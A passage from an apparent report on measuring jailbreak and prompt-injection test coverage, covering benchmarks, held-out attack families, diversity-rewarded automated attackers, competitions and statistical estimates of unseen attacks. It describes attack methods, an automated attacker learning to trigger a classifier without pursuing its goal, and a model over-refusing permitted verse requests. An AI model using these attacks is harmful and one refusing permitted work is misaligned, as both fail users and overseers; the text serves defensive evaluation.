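Eighty are also enough. Number the hazards $h = 0,\dots,9$ and the families $f = 0,\dots,7$, run one test for each combination of the two, and choose the style and language by

$$\text{style} = (h+f) \bmod 6, \qquad \text{language} = (h+2f) \bmod 5,$$

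where "mod" means the remainder after division. Use a single message when $h<5$ and $f<4$, or when neither holds, and a conversation otherwise. Every pair then appears at least once.

The choice of tests matters more than their number. A company could also use 80 tests to try every family against every hazard, all in single messages of English prose. That suite would cover 137 of the 366 pairs, or 37%. Testers can calculate this for a suite they already have. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes measures that work for any set of tests, even one not designed for coverage.

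Pairwise testing can miss weaknesses that depend on three or more particular values. Suppose an attack works only when it combines role-play, verse and Hindi. 80 tests can cover at most 80 of the grid's 240 combinations of family, style and language, which leaves at least two thirds untested. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 480 tests.

Kuhn and colleagues describe a NASA application in which a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. No more than two values were needed for 93%, and no more than three for 98%. Across all the systems they studied, no failure needed more than six values, but they warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more. Their evidence comes from ordinary software, where the same input usually triggers the same fault, and jailbreaks may depend on longer combinations. Timm and colleagues observe that jailbreaks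 often become more effective when attackers combine techniques, and recommend that companies test the combinations.

The grid for Timm and colleagues' leaderboard is far too large to fill. Each jailbreak starts with one of 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request. The tester can add any of 21 supporting techniques, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, at most one of 17 transformations, such as an encoding, and one of six follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues spread their 1,000 random jailbreaks evenly over the core strategies and chose the other parts at random. Even if every jailbreak had included a transformation, nearly 30 of the 391 pairings of strategy and transformation would probably never have come up. A covering design would have included them all. However, random sampling lets testers estimate the success rate over the whole space. They can't do this with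 the overall failure rate from a covering design, because the design isn't a random sample.

The leaderboard also saved effort by testing in stages. Every jailbreak was first tested on eight requests in each domain, and only those that worked on at least four went on to 24 more and then to the full 72. If grading is accurate, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests passes the first stage about 97% of the time, while one that works on 25% passes about 11% of the time. This threshold suits a search for universal jailbreaks, but a company worried about narrow ones would need a lower one.

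### What the labels hide

A claim to have covered every pair means little without a list of the dimensions. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, explains that what a covering design guarantees depends on how testers divide a test into factors. In the example grid, a tester could merge style and language into one dimension with 30 values, such as "Hindi verse". Covering every pair would then take at least 300 tests and include every combination of hazard, style and language. A tester who kept style and language separate could also truthfully report full pairwise coverage after 80 tests.

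The boundaries between attack families are also partly a matter of choice. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, maps MLCommons' jailbreak categories onto its own, and several of them split across two or more PIAtlas categories. Automated search for jailbreaks falls outside the PIAtlas scheme because it describes how an attacker finds a prompt rather than what the prompt is like. Two companies that each report "eight families" may therefore have tested quite different attacks.

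A cell can also contain prompts that don't match its label. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) built a grid of 14 hazards, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, which makes 420 cells, and used a language model to write prompts for them. With the same number of prompts, this method found nearly twice as many unsafe answers as existing fixed datasets, although part of the gain came from letting the language model search the web for current topics. One of the older datasets mentioned fentanyl once in 839 entries about drugs.

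But some of the example prompts that Ugarte and colleagues publish aren't harmful. One asks how communities could prevent cruelty to animals, and another asks how to discipline a child without violence. A model should answer both, so a safe answer to such a prompt would fill the cell without testing the safeguard.

*RACC* (2026) measures which pairs of safety-related concepts a set of prompts activates inside the model, so it doesn't need hand-written labels. This might reveal that two differently labelled prompts test the same thing, but it requires access to the model's internals. High coverage of any kind can also be a poor guide to whether a test finds faults. *M$^3$-Test* cites earlier work on neural networks in which raising the share of activated neurons did not reliably expose more defects, so it judges test suites by the failures they find. A coverage map is useful for showing what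 testers left out, but a company shouldn't use the share of filled cells as a safety score.

### Testing style one feature at a time

In the poetry study, length, vocabulary and metaphor changed along with the form, so the effect of verse alone was unclear. A row labelled "verse" has the same problem. Testing matched versions of the same request can separate the effects of these features.

In the tart example, the tester starts with a plain request for the forbidden recipe, then writes four new versions that each change one feature and are as similar in length as possible. The first uses the past tense, asking how bakers used to make the tart. The second is formal, the third refers to the tart only by metaphor, and the fourth breaks the original words into lines of verse. If the budget allows, the tester can also write all 16 combinations of the four features. Comparing the eight versions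 that have metaphor with the eight that don't gives the average effect of metaphor, and the full set shows whether metaphor works only in verse.

Matching also makes the results more precise. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 200 plain requests and to 40 of the same requests in verse. If 22 requests changed from a safe answer to a harmful one and two changed the other way, the increase is 10 points. Let $b$ and $c$ be the numbers that changed in each direction and $n$ the number of requests. The standard error is then

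$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}.$$

Two unrelated sets of 200 requests with the same rates would give about 3.5 points. Chatbots' answers involve some randomness, so the tester should also send the plain request twice to see how many answers change when the wording stays the same.

**Testers should check that each rewritten request keeps its original meaning.** People who haven't seen the original can write down what the rewritten request asks for, and somebody else can compare their descriptions with the original. The MLCommons benchmark discards invalid transformations and replaces them. Timm and colleagues handle the problem during grading, where human graders count an attack as failed if the technique distorted the attacker's goal. This prevents false successes, but clumsy rewriting can then make a model look robust. Testers should therefore report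 how many rewritten requests failed the check.

**Add harmless requests in the same style.** These can expose blanket refusal of a style, just as they can for jailbreak wrappers. In this imaginary example, the model refuses most verse:

| Requests refused | Plain prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden recipes | 95% | 90% |
| Permitted recipes | 2% | 60% |

Because the model also turns away most permitted recipes in verse, its 90% is weak evidence that it recognises the forbidden ones.

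**Tests should use several independent rewriters.** One model wrote all 1,200 machine-made poems in the poetry study, so its habits may have affected every result. A better test would use at least two models from different companies and a person, and would report a rate for each. The model under test shouldn't be one of the rewriters. If the rates were 10%, 12% and 45%, the 22% average would hide the third rewriter's much higher rate, and the tester would want to find out what that rewriter did differently.

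The test is practical to run. With 100 forbidden and 100 permitted requests, 16 versions and three rewriters, it takes 9,600 prompts. Checking the meaning of every prompt by hand would take the most work, but people could check a random sample instead.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The fullest published attempt to build a jailbreak test from a coverage map is the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026 by Maple and colleagues. Its map comes from an earlier paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that without a formal classification, an outside auditor can't tell why a tester included some attacks and left out others, and widely publicised jailbreaks tend to dominate the test.

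The classification sorts attacks by how they manipulate the prompt. It has four families, which divide into eight categories and then into 17 narrower mechanisms:

- **Perturbation** changes the surface of a request, for example through misspellings or rewording.
- **Encoding abuse** hides the request in a code or a data format.
- **Overt carriers** include role-play and open instructions to ignore the rules.
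- **Composition and ordering** includes splitting a request into fragments and rearranging them.

The researchers assign each attack to exactly one mechanism, choosing the dominant one if the attack combines several. When a new attack fits nowhere, they look for others that work the same way and add a branch only if it helps explain them. These rules make the classification consistent but hide combinations of mechanisms, which Timm and colleagues found very effective.

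The paper has no separate family for attacks based on style. A request in verse would probably count as rewording, a mechanism the paper describes mainly as using synonyms and restructuring sentences. The researchers also used only English-language sources, so they may have missed attacks discussed in other languages.

#### How the benchmark works

The benchmark starts from about 12,000 public prompts in AILuminate, MLCommons' test of ordinary safety. Twelve models answered them, and the researchers kept the prompts that got an unsafe answer from at least two models, preferring those that most models had handled safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 clear, short requests for each of 11 hazards, making 264 seed prompts.

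Each of the eight systems received the seeds in their original form and as transformed by 12 attacks. The researchers left one attack out of the analysis because the automated judge couldn't handle it. They chose the systems by a fixed rule based on monthly downloads, with at most one model per company in each of two size classes. Three systems had up to 31 billion parameters and five were larger.

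Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. The gap differed sharply between smaller and larger systems. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. The gap in version 0.5 of the benchmark was 19.8 points, but that version used different systems, attacks and judges, so the decrease doesn't show that models have improved.

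The rate of unsafe answers varied widely by type of attack. Role-play and templates got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers, which put the request inside a structure such as a data format, got them 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules and both kinds of perturbation got them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, barely more often than plain requests did. If perturbation includes verse, those low rates don't represent the whole category, because verse worked well on many models in the poetry study.

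Responses to plain requests also poorly predicted which hazards were vulnerable to attack. For violent crime, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% (three of 192) without an attack to 16.67% under attack. For indiscriminate weapons, it rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

#### Safer under attack

Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The published results can't show whether this negative gap reflects real robustness or something else, such as models refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues say they may later test separately for refusals triggered by a jailbreak's form and refusals triggered by the hazard.

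The choice of seeds may also have contributed. Each seed, in its original wording, had to get unsafe answers from at least two models. Some of that success probably depended on the exact wording and would disappear when an attack changed it. Selecting seeds this way would therefore raise the baseline and shrink the gap.

Judge errors are a more serious problem. On answers that people had labelled, the automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers, even if all of them were safe. It actually flagged 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without attacks, so the error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. The most likely reason is that the labelled answers, all responses to jailbreaks, were harder to grade than the benchmark's answers, many of which may have been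 plain refusals.

So nobody can use the published error rates to correct the published results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-answer rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to rank systems against a common reference. That is plausible for large differences but less convincing for the three negative gaps, because the judge may make different errors on plain and attacked answers.

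#### What version 1.0 leaves empty

| Dimension | Covered | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 11 categories | Specialised advice, such as medical or legal |
| Mechanisms | 7 of 8 categories in the results | Content framing and deception, and at least 6 of the 17 mechanisms |
| Attackers | Known techniques, fixed in advance | New techniques, and attacks revised against the tested system |
| Length | Single messages | Conversations |
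| Medium | Text | Images, tools and agents |
| Systems | Open-weight models | Closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 |

As the last row shows, the benchmark includes none of the main commercial models, which limits what it can contribute to the study of provider safety reports. Maple and colleagues left them out because running open models allowed MLCommons to keep the prompts private, and because the terms of service of closed models may forbid adversarial testing. They plan to add closed models later.

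The researchers meant to exclude any model that had helped create the attacks, but one of the systems they tested, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped write one. They found the overlap after running the tests, disclosed it, and calculated that it couldn't have changed the system's grade.

### What a report should state

The benchmarks that companies highlight when they release a model often serve as "flexible narrative devices", according to Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. A company that can choose its benchmarks afresh for each release can usually find some that show progress. A fixed list of things to disclose would make that harder. For a robustness figure, the list might look like this:

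| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, safeguards and access tier | A result for one configuration may not hold for another |
| Requests per hazard, and how testers chose them | Requests that beat an older model flatter a newer one |
| Attack families, styles, languages and lengths, with the number of attempts for each | The mix determines the average |
| Which attack sources also supplied training data or patches, with separate results for the others | Familiar attacks can hide weakness against new ones |
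| Attempt budget, in messages as well as attempts | Attempts vary in length |
| The judge, its instructions, and its error rates in both directions on similar answers | False alarms can make up most of a low rate |
| Refusals of harmless requests in the same form | Blanket refusal looks like robustness |
| Counts for the most successful attack family and the worst hazard | An attacker will use whatever works best |
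| Empty cells | A blank in a report could mean several different things |

Companies should mark each empty cell with the reason it is empty. Testers may not have tried the combination, or may have used too few prompts to report a rate. The company may have a result it considers too dangerous to publish. Some combinations make no sense. Timm and colleagues, for example, never stacked two transformations because models tend not to understand the result. For most attack families, OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6 Astra do not show which reason applies.

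A full map with 4,800 cells would be unreadable in print, but a company could publish it as a data file and put the totals for each dimension in the report. It could also list the pairs it never tested. This would take little work if the testers had labelled their prompts from the beginning.

### Secrecy and training to the test

MLCommons follows only part of this list. It publishes the hazards, the attack categories, the judging stages and the judge's error rates. It withholds the prompts, the code, the judge's instructions and the names of the 12 attacks. It gives each system an overall grade and a resilience gap, but publishes results by hazard and attack category only as averages across all systems. Authorised auditors can see the rest, and one member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

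MLCommons has two good reasons for withholding attacks. Publishing a working jailbreak is more dangerous for open-weight models, because nobody can patch them once people have downloaded them. Developers might also train on the published prompts or tune their models to a known judge, which would raise their scores without making the models safer. Maple and colleagues regard publication as irreversible, so they weigh the worst realistic harm from each release instead of the most likely one. They also withhold detailed results for individual systems because the judge isn't yet accurate enough to give such sensitive results a proper margin of error.

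The seeds are less well protected because they come from AILuminate's public practice set, so a developer could already have trained on the plain requests. That would lower the baseline rate of unsafe answers and could make the resilience gap look larger. MLCommons plans to switch to its private set.

Neither reason justifies hiding which of the 17 mechanisms the benchmark tested. The classification is already public, so an attacker would learn little from seeing which mechanisms were tested. Developers might train against those mechanisms, but a model that learned to resist a whole mechanism would actually be safer. The problem is a model learning particular prompts, and those could stay secret. MLCommons itself wants benchmarks to state which mechanisms they cover and which they don't, yet a reader of version 1.0 can work out only that at least six are missing from the results.

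Publishing empty cells is riskier than publishing full ones because it could show attackers where to look. The risk seems small for most hazards, since anyone can try a request in Portuguese verse within minutes and an untested cell isn't necessarily a weak one. For biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic, a company might reasonably show its gaps only to government testers and auditors until it has filled them. It could still publish how many cells are empty and who has seen the list.

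Timm and colleagues take a similar approach. Their public report describes the types of technique and how many of each they used, but redacts details of the successful jailbreaks. Frontier companies received the full version before publication. Governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request it.

Controlled access works only if the people who get it are independent of the company. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that in-house evaluation is not enough, and call for stronger third-party evaluation and disclosure of flaws. An outsider who can see the coverage map can choose which cells to rerun, which is a better check than repeating tests the company picked, because the company already knows those results.

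### What the law requires

No major AI law sets a minimum for attack coverage. The European Union comes closest. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. Companies may sign the EU's Code of Practice for these models to show that they comply. Signatories commit to safeguards that withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. They must describe their tests and scoring to the EU's AI Office and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would help an official spot a badly labelled cell. But the Code doesn't specify which attack families, languages or attempt budgets companies must cover, and the public may see only a summary.

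California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so jailbreaks that produce self-harm advice or ordinary fraud mostly fall outside it. A company may redact details for reasons including public safety and trade secrets, but it must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years. This redaction rule would suit a coverage map well, though the law does not require companies to make one.

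New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Incident reports may expose gaps in testing, but only after something has gone wrong.

Illinois goes further and is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can readily check whether a company kept the promises in its own framework, but almost any amount of testing will satisfy a framework that promises only "extensive red teaming". If the framework instead commits the company to a coverage map with stated budgets and marked gaps, the auditor can compare the map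 with the test records.

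## Searching for unseen attacks and estimating what remains

A coverage map contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Testers can simulate a new attack by hiding a known one from the developers. They can also search for new attacks, with machines or people, and then use statistics to estimate roughly how much the search has missed.

### Leaving a family out

In a held-out family test, developers build a defence using some attack families, and testers attack it with another. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies this test to attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. The researchers trained their detector four times, each time leaving out a different one of four attack families and then testing on it. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks and raised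 no false alarms.

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because all four families try to get the same hidden text out of the model. A detector that had learned to recognise any request for that text would catch all four families.

Passing a held-out test is stronger evidence of robustness when the held-out attack family is less like the training families. For example, a model trained on role-play about a pastry cook passes an easy test if it refuses to give the forbidden tart recipe in a story about a ship's cook. Refusing a Hindi verse request for it would be better evidence. But giving in to the ship's cook story would show a more basic problem than giving in to the verse.

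*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) shows how much the choice of attack families matters. It trains a defence on the basic operations that make up a jailbreak and tests it on unseen jailbreaks. Operations taken from the attacks ReNeLLM and CodeAttack helped a great deal, while those from PAIR and FlipAttack helped less. The paper suggests that the defence works best on unseen strategies related to the ones it was trained on.

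There is no standard measure of this distance, but testers can check it roughly by training a second copy of the defence with the held-out family included. If the second copy does no better, the family contained little that was new to the defence. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a defence that adjusts selected parts of the network. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and computer-optimised text to the training raised this only to 96.6%. It is encouraging that the defence worked without training on jailbreaks, but families that make so little difference to training are poor stand-ins for a future attack that gets through.

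Testers can also check whether two families succeed on the same requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compared a genetic search, which evolves prompts over many generations, with an attack driven by a language model:

| Safeguard | Genetic search succeeded | Language-model attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that primes the model to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Guard | 3% | 19% |

The genetic search tried about 30 times as many candidate prompts per request, which probably explains why it did better against the priming prompt. But the language-model attack got past the guard six times as often. Of 300 attempts, 55 got past the guard only with the language-model attack and six only with the genetic search. A tester using only the genetic search would have thought the guard stopped almost everything.

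Many attacks that look new may closely resemble old ones. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of the skills that jailbreaks use and found that it could largely explain jailbreaks that weren't used to build it. Models trained on varied combinations of these skills also resisted unseen jailbreaks well. So a held-out family of attacks that only recombines familiar skills is still worth testing, because many real attackers will do the same, but it can't show how well a model would resist an attack that uses a new skill.

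### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

Researchers in image recognition had the same worry years earlier. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, proposed six attacks for testing only, including computer-generated fog and snow that an attacker adjusts to cause the most errors. They trained classifiers against a standard attack that changes each pixel slightly, then measured robustness to that attack and the six unseen ones. A score of 100 on an attack means that a classifier does as well as the best ones trained on that attack.

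| Largest pixel change in training | Score on the standard attack | Average score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks in training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training improved robustness to all the attacks. Stronger training raised the score on the standard attack up to a point, but made the classifiers less robust to the unseen attacks. A developer who looked only at the middle column would have chosen the classifier trained at 16, which is less robust to unseen attacks than the one trained at 4.

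### Keeping the test secret

Kang and colleagues asked other researchers not to train on their six attacks. A company under pressure to show progress might train on held-out attacks anyway. Even an honest company turns a held-out attack family into a regression test as soon as it patches the failures those attacks exposed.

A rotating secret set slows this down. An outside body could hold twelve attack families, use four of them to test each new model, and tell the developer only the score. After the release, it would hand over those four for training and replace them with new ones. It should also run the previous model on each new set, because otherwise a higher score might only mean that the set was easier.

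Rotation has limits. Even bare scores leak information if a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep the best. A secret set is useful for testing a model against attacks its developers didn't prepare for, but people still have to think of the attack families, and some future attacks will surprise the testers too.

### Rewarding attackers for variety

An automated attacker could find attacks that no person has thought of, but one trained only to succeed tends to find something that works and repeat it.

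In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker against a small defender that was also learning and measured how the diversity of its attacks changed. At each stage, Tava asked the attacker for eight attacks on each of 26 requests and measured how far apart they were in meaning. After 24 updates, the attacker's success rate against the original defender had risen by between 58 and 81 percentage points in the three runs, but its attacks had kept only 61% to 63% of their original spread. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the confidence intervals are less reliable than usual, but the three runs ended with nearly the same spread.

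One remedy is *quality-diversity search*, which keeps the best attack of each kind instead of only the single best attack. In Rainbow Teaming, a method that *AutoPI* (2026) describes, people draw up a grid of hazards and attack styles, and the search tries to find a working attack for every cell. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trained attackers on a similar grid and covered about 28% more of it than earlier methods. This kind of search is a good way to fill in a coverage map, but it can't add categories that the grid's designers left out.

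OpenAI tried a method that doesn't need a fixed list of styles. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, describe the following procedure:

1. A language model produces thousands of varied goals for the attacker, each with its own grading question.
2. The attacker writes an attack for one goal and learns whether it worked.
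3. It then writes another attack for the same goal, with its earlier attempts in view.
4. Its reward is higher if the attack works and if its style differs from that of every earlier attempt.

For step 4, the researchers represent each attack as a list of numbers and remove the part that reflects the goal. What remains is a rough description of style, $\phi_{\text{style}}$. The diversity reward for attack $p_T$ is

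$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big),$$

where "sim" measures similarity. Without the subtraction, two attacks that used the same template to ask about different crimes would count as different. The researchers also penalised long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise look original by padding its prompts with arbitrary text.

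Researchers tested several attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. A style diversity of zero would mean that all the attacks had the same style.

| Attacker | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained with an earlier diversity reward | 69% | 0.21 |
| Trained with the style reward | 79% | 0.48 |

The style reward made the attacks much more varied and modestly less successful. However, an attack counted as successful here if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the answer. When Beutel and colleagues graded the answers on whether they met the attacker's assigned goal, the success rate for this kind of attacker was only 3%. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the classifier without pursuing that goal. The diversity scores may also overstate variety, since the attacks produced with the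 earlier diversity reward looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

### New families or old ones reworded?

Attackers have continued to exploit diversity rewards. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two recent prompt injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both of which encourage varied wording. Against a small Qwen model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. The study then trained defenders on each attacker's successes and tested them against three attacks they had not been trained on.

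In three of four comparisons, training on PISmith's larger collection of successful attacks produced a worse defender than training on RL-Hammer's. In the clearest case, the strongest unfamiliar attack succeeded on 47.5% of tasks after training on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. Each test had only 40 tasks, so this is a difference of eight tasks, and the results differed by one task in another comparison. Still, collecting more successful attacks didn't guarantee a better defence, probably because PISmith was applying the same few strategies to more tasks.

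PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead of new wording. A language model describes how each successful attack misleads the agent. PIPETTE builds a dictionary of strategies from these descriptions and gives a higher reward to successful attacks that the dictionary can't explain. To compare attackers, He and colleagues scored how well each one's dictionary explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on the Qwen model and 0.35 on a Llama model, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

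Since a language model both writes the descriptions and grades the explanations, these scores could partly reflect that model's tendencies. The defenders' performance is better evidence. On one benchmark, adaptive attacks succeeded against PIPETTE's defenders in 0% to 10% of cases. But PIPETTE also trains its defenders in a new way, so this result can't be attributed entirely to the wider search.

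Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, had less success with an evolutionary search. They sorted prompts into "species" so that one successful lineage wouldn't crowd out the rest. In every version they tried, the best prompts still became more alike in meaning. Keeping more species didn't reliably help, and changing the measure of similarity changed which prompts were grouped together. A company that reports a diversity score should therefore name the similarity measure it used.

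Other tools get their breadth from catalogues of known techniques. The red-teaming agent in Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, combines more than 45 known attacks with more than 450 ways of transforming a prompt. Its developers work for Dreadnode, which makes the software. Such an agent can quickly test many combinations, but all of them are built from known parts.

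In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) applied the held-out design to the attacker. They trained a small model to pursue some harmful goals and tested it on others, judging its success with detectors that weren't used in training. It was more effective on the new goals than the same model without the training. The separate detectors make it less likely that the attacker had merely learned to fool the grader it trained against. But the test held out kinds of harm rather than attack methods, so it doesn't show whether the attacker could invent a new method.

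So far, most of these methods find variants and new combinations of known techniques. The best candidate for a new attack family found by automated search is the fake chain-of-thought attack, which GPT-Red discovered as the defenders it faced improved. This suggests that training against a strong, changing opponent may produce more original attacks than using a diversity score, although no study here compares the two directly.

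### Competitions and government testers

Gray Swan, which supplied the prompt injections for OpenAI's Astra tests, also runs public competitions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse one in which people tried to hijack AI agents built on 13 frontier models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts, an average of about 600 each, and hijacked every model at least once. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models weren't always more secure.

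The organisers later replayed the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A company with several models to test therefore has good reason to put its best people on the most robust one and replay their attacks on the rest. The result also adds to the doubts about test sets built from attacks on older models.

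People can also attack parts of a system that a prompt-writing program doesn't reach. In July 2025, a CAISI team examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the team found two previously unknown flaws in the software. The testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

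An automated attacker that only rewrites prompts would have found at most one link in this chain. But the CAISI team did have AI help in finding the flaws, from ChatGPT Agent itself.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards over the same summer and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described product configuration faults that let harmful content in or out without moderation. The institute also found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, using manual and automated attacks. Its testers could read the monitors' reasoning and switch off individual safeguards, and OpenAI had disabled account bans for them. By the end, they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while developing an attack, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was finished.

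Machines have overtaken people in some respects. GPT-Red outperformed human competitors, and an automated attacker can try thousands of slight variations that would bore a person. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-Red's attacks varied a good deal even within a single training scenario. For now, people still seem to be better at choosing what to attack.

Competitions also miss some attacks, because participants look for whatever earns a prize. The Fable 5 bounty, for example, paid only for completed offensive tasks. A contest that pays for each success encourages people to reuse one good trick, while one that pays only for the first success on each model gives them no reason to look for a second attack. Organisers who want variety could pay extra for the first example of each new kind of attack, but someone would have to judge what counts as new.

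OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) also mentions that as models become more capable, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous, a problem that has grown since.

### How many kinds are left?

Suppose a search has produced 200 successful attacks. The testers sort them into 40 kinds, 18 of which have appeared only once. They want to know the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind.

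A formula from codebreaking gives an estimate. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem during the Second World War, as part of the effort to break the German Enigma ciphers. If $N$ is the number of successes and $N_1$ the number of kinds seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{18}{200} = 9\%.$$

To see why this works, suppose each of the 200 successes in turn had come last. Exactly 18 of them would have been new, because each is the only one of its kind among the 200.

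The estimate is fairly rough at this sample size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most about $0.618/N$ for $N$ successes. With 200 successes, the typical error is up to 5.6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 4% or 14%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a stricter guarantee that bounds the error at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence and 200 successes, the bound is about 36 points, which is nearly useless. Reducing it to five points would take roughly 10,000 successes.

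The 9% also doesn't show how many kinds of attack remain unseen or how harmful they are. There could be one fairly common kind that the testers were unlucky to miss, or a thousand very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how the testers sort attacks into kinds. If they merged some of the rare kinds so that only six kinds had a single example, the estimate would fall to 3% without any change in the attacks.

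The most serious problem is that the formula assumes independent draws from a fixed source. Attackers break this assumption in several ways:

- **They repeat what works.** An automated attacker that has settled on three strategies could produce 200 successes and no singletons, and the estimate would be zero. The attacker has run out of ideas, but other attackers may not have.
- **They copy each other.** Once a trick spreads through a competition, its many copies make the search look more complete than it is.
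- **They respond to the defence.** When a company blocks the common kinds, attackers turn to methods that were rare or absent before.
- **They follow incentives.** A prize for originality produces more singletons, which pushes the estimate up.

A low estimate therefore shows only that *this search* is unlikely to find much more if it continues unchanged, not that the model has few weaknesses left. A high estimate is more useful because it shows that the testers stopped too early, for example when one in ten successful attacks was still of a new kind.

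### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Good–Turing estimation relies on counting successful attacks, but a test against a strong model may produce none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case, based on the statistics of extreme events.

A prompt that the model refuses today may still have a tiny chance of getting a harmful answer on another try. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, $p$, for every prompt in a test and convert it to a score:

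$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

They plot the ten highest scores against how rare each one is, draw a straight line through them, and extend it to much larger numbers of prompts. The use of a straight line is based on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample tend to grow with sample size.

In this imaginary example, a company tested 1,000 prompts and got no harmful answers. The first two rows summarise its measurements, and the other rows are calculated from the line.

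| Prompt | Chance of a harmful answer per try |
|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| Riskiest 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

Measuring such small chances by repeated sampling would take a great many tries. Testers looking for one specific answer can instead calculate its probability directly from the model. For harmful answers in general, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a shortcut. Researchers create deliberately unsafe versions of the model, collect their harmful answers, and calculate how likely the original model is to give the same ones.

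### How accurate are the forecasts?

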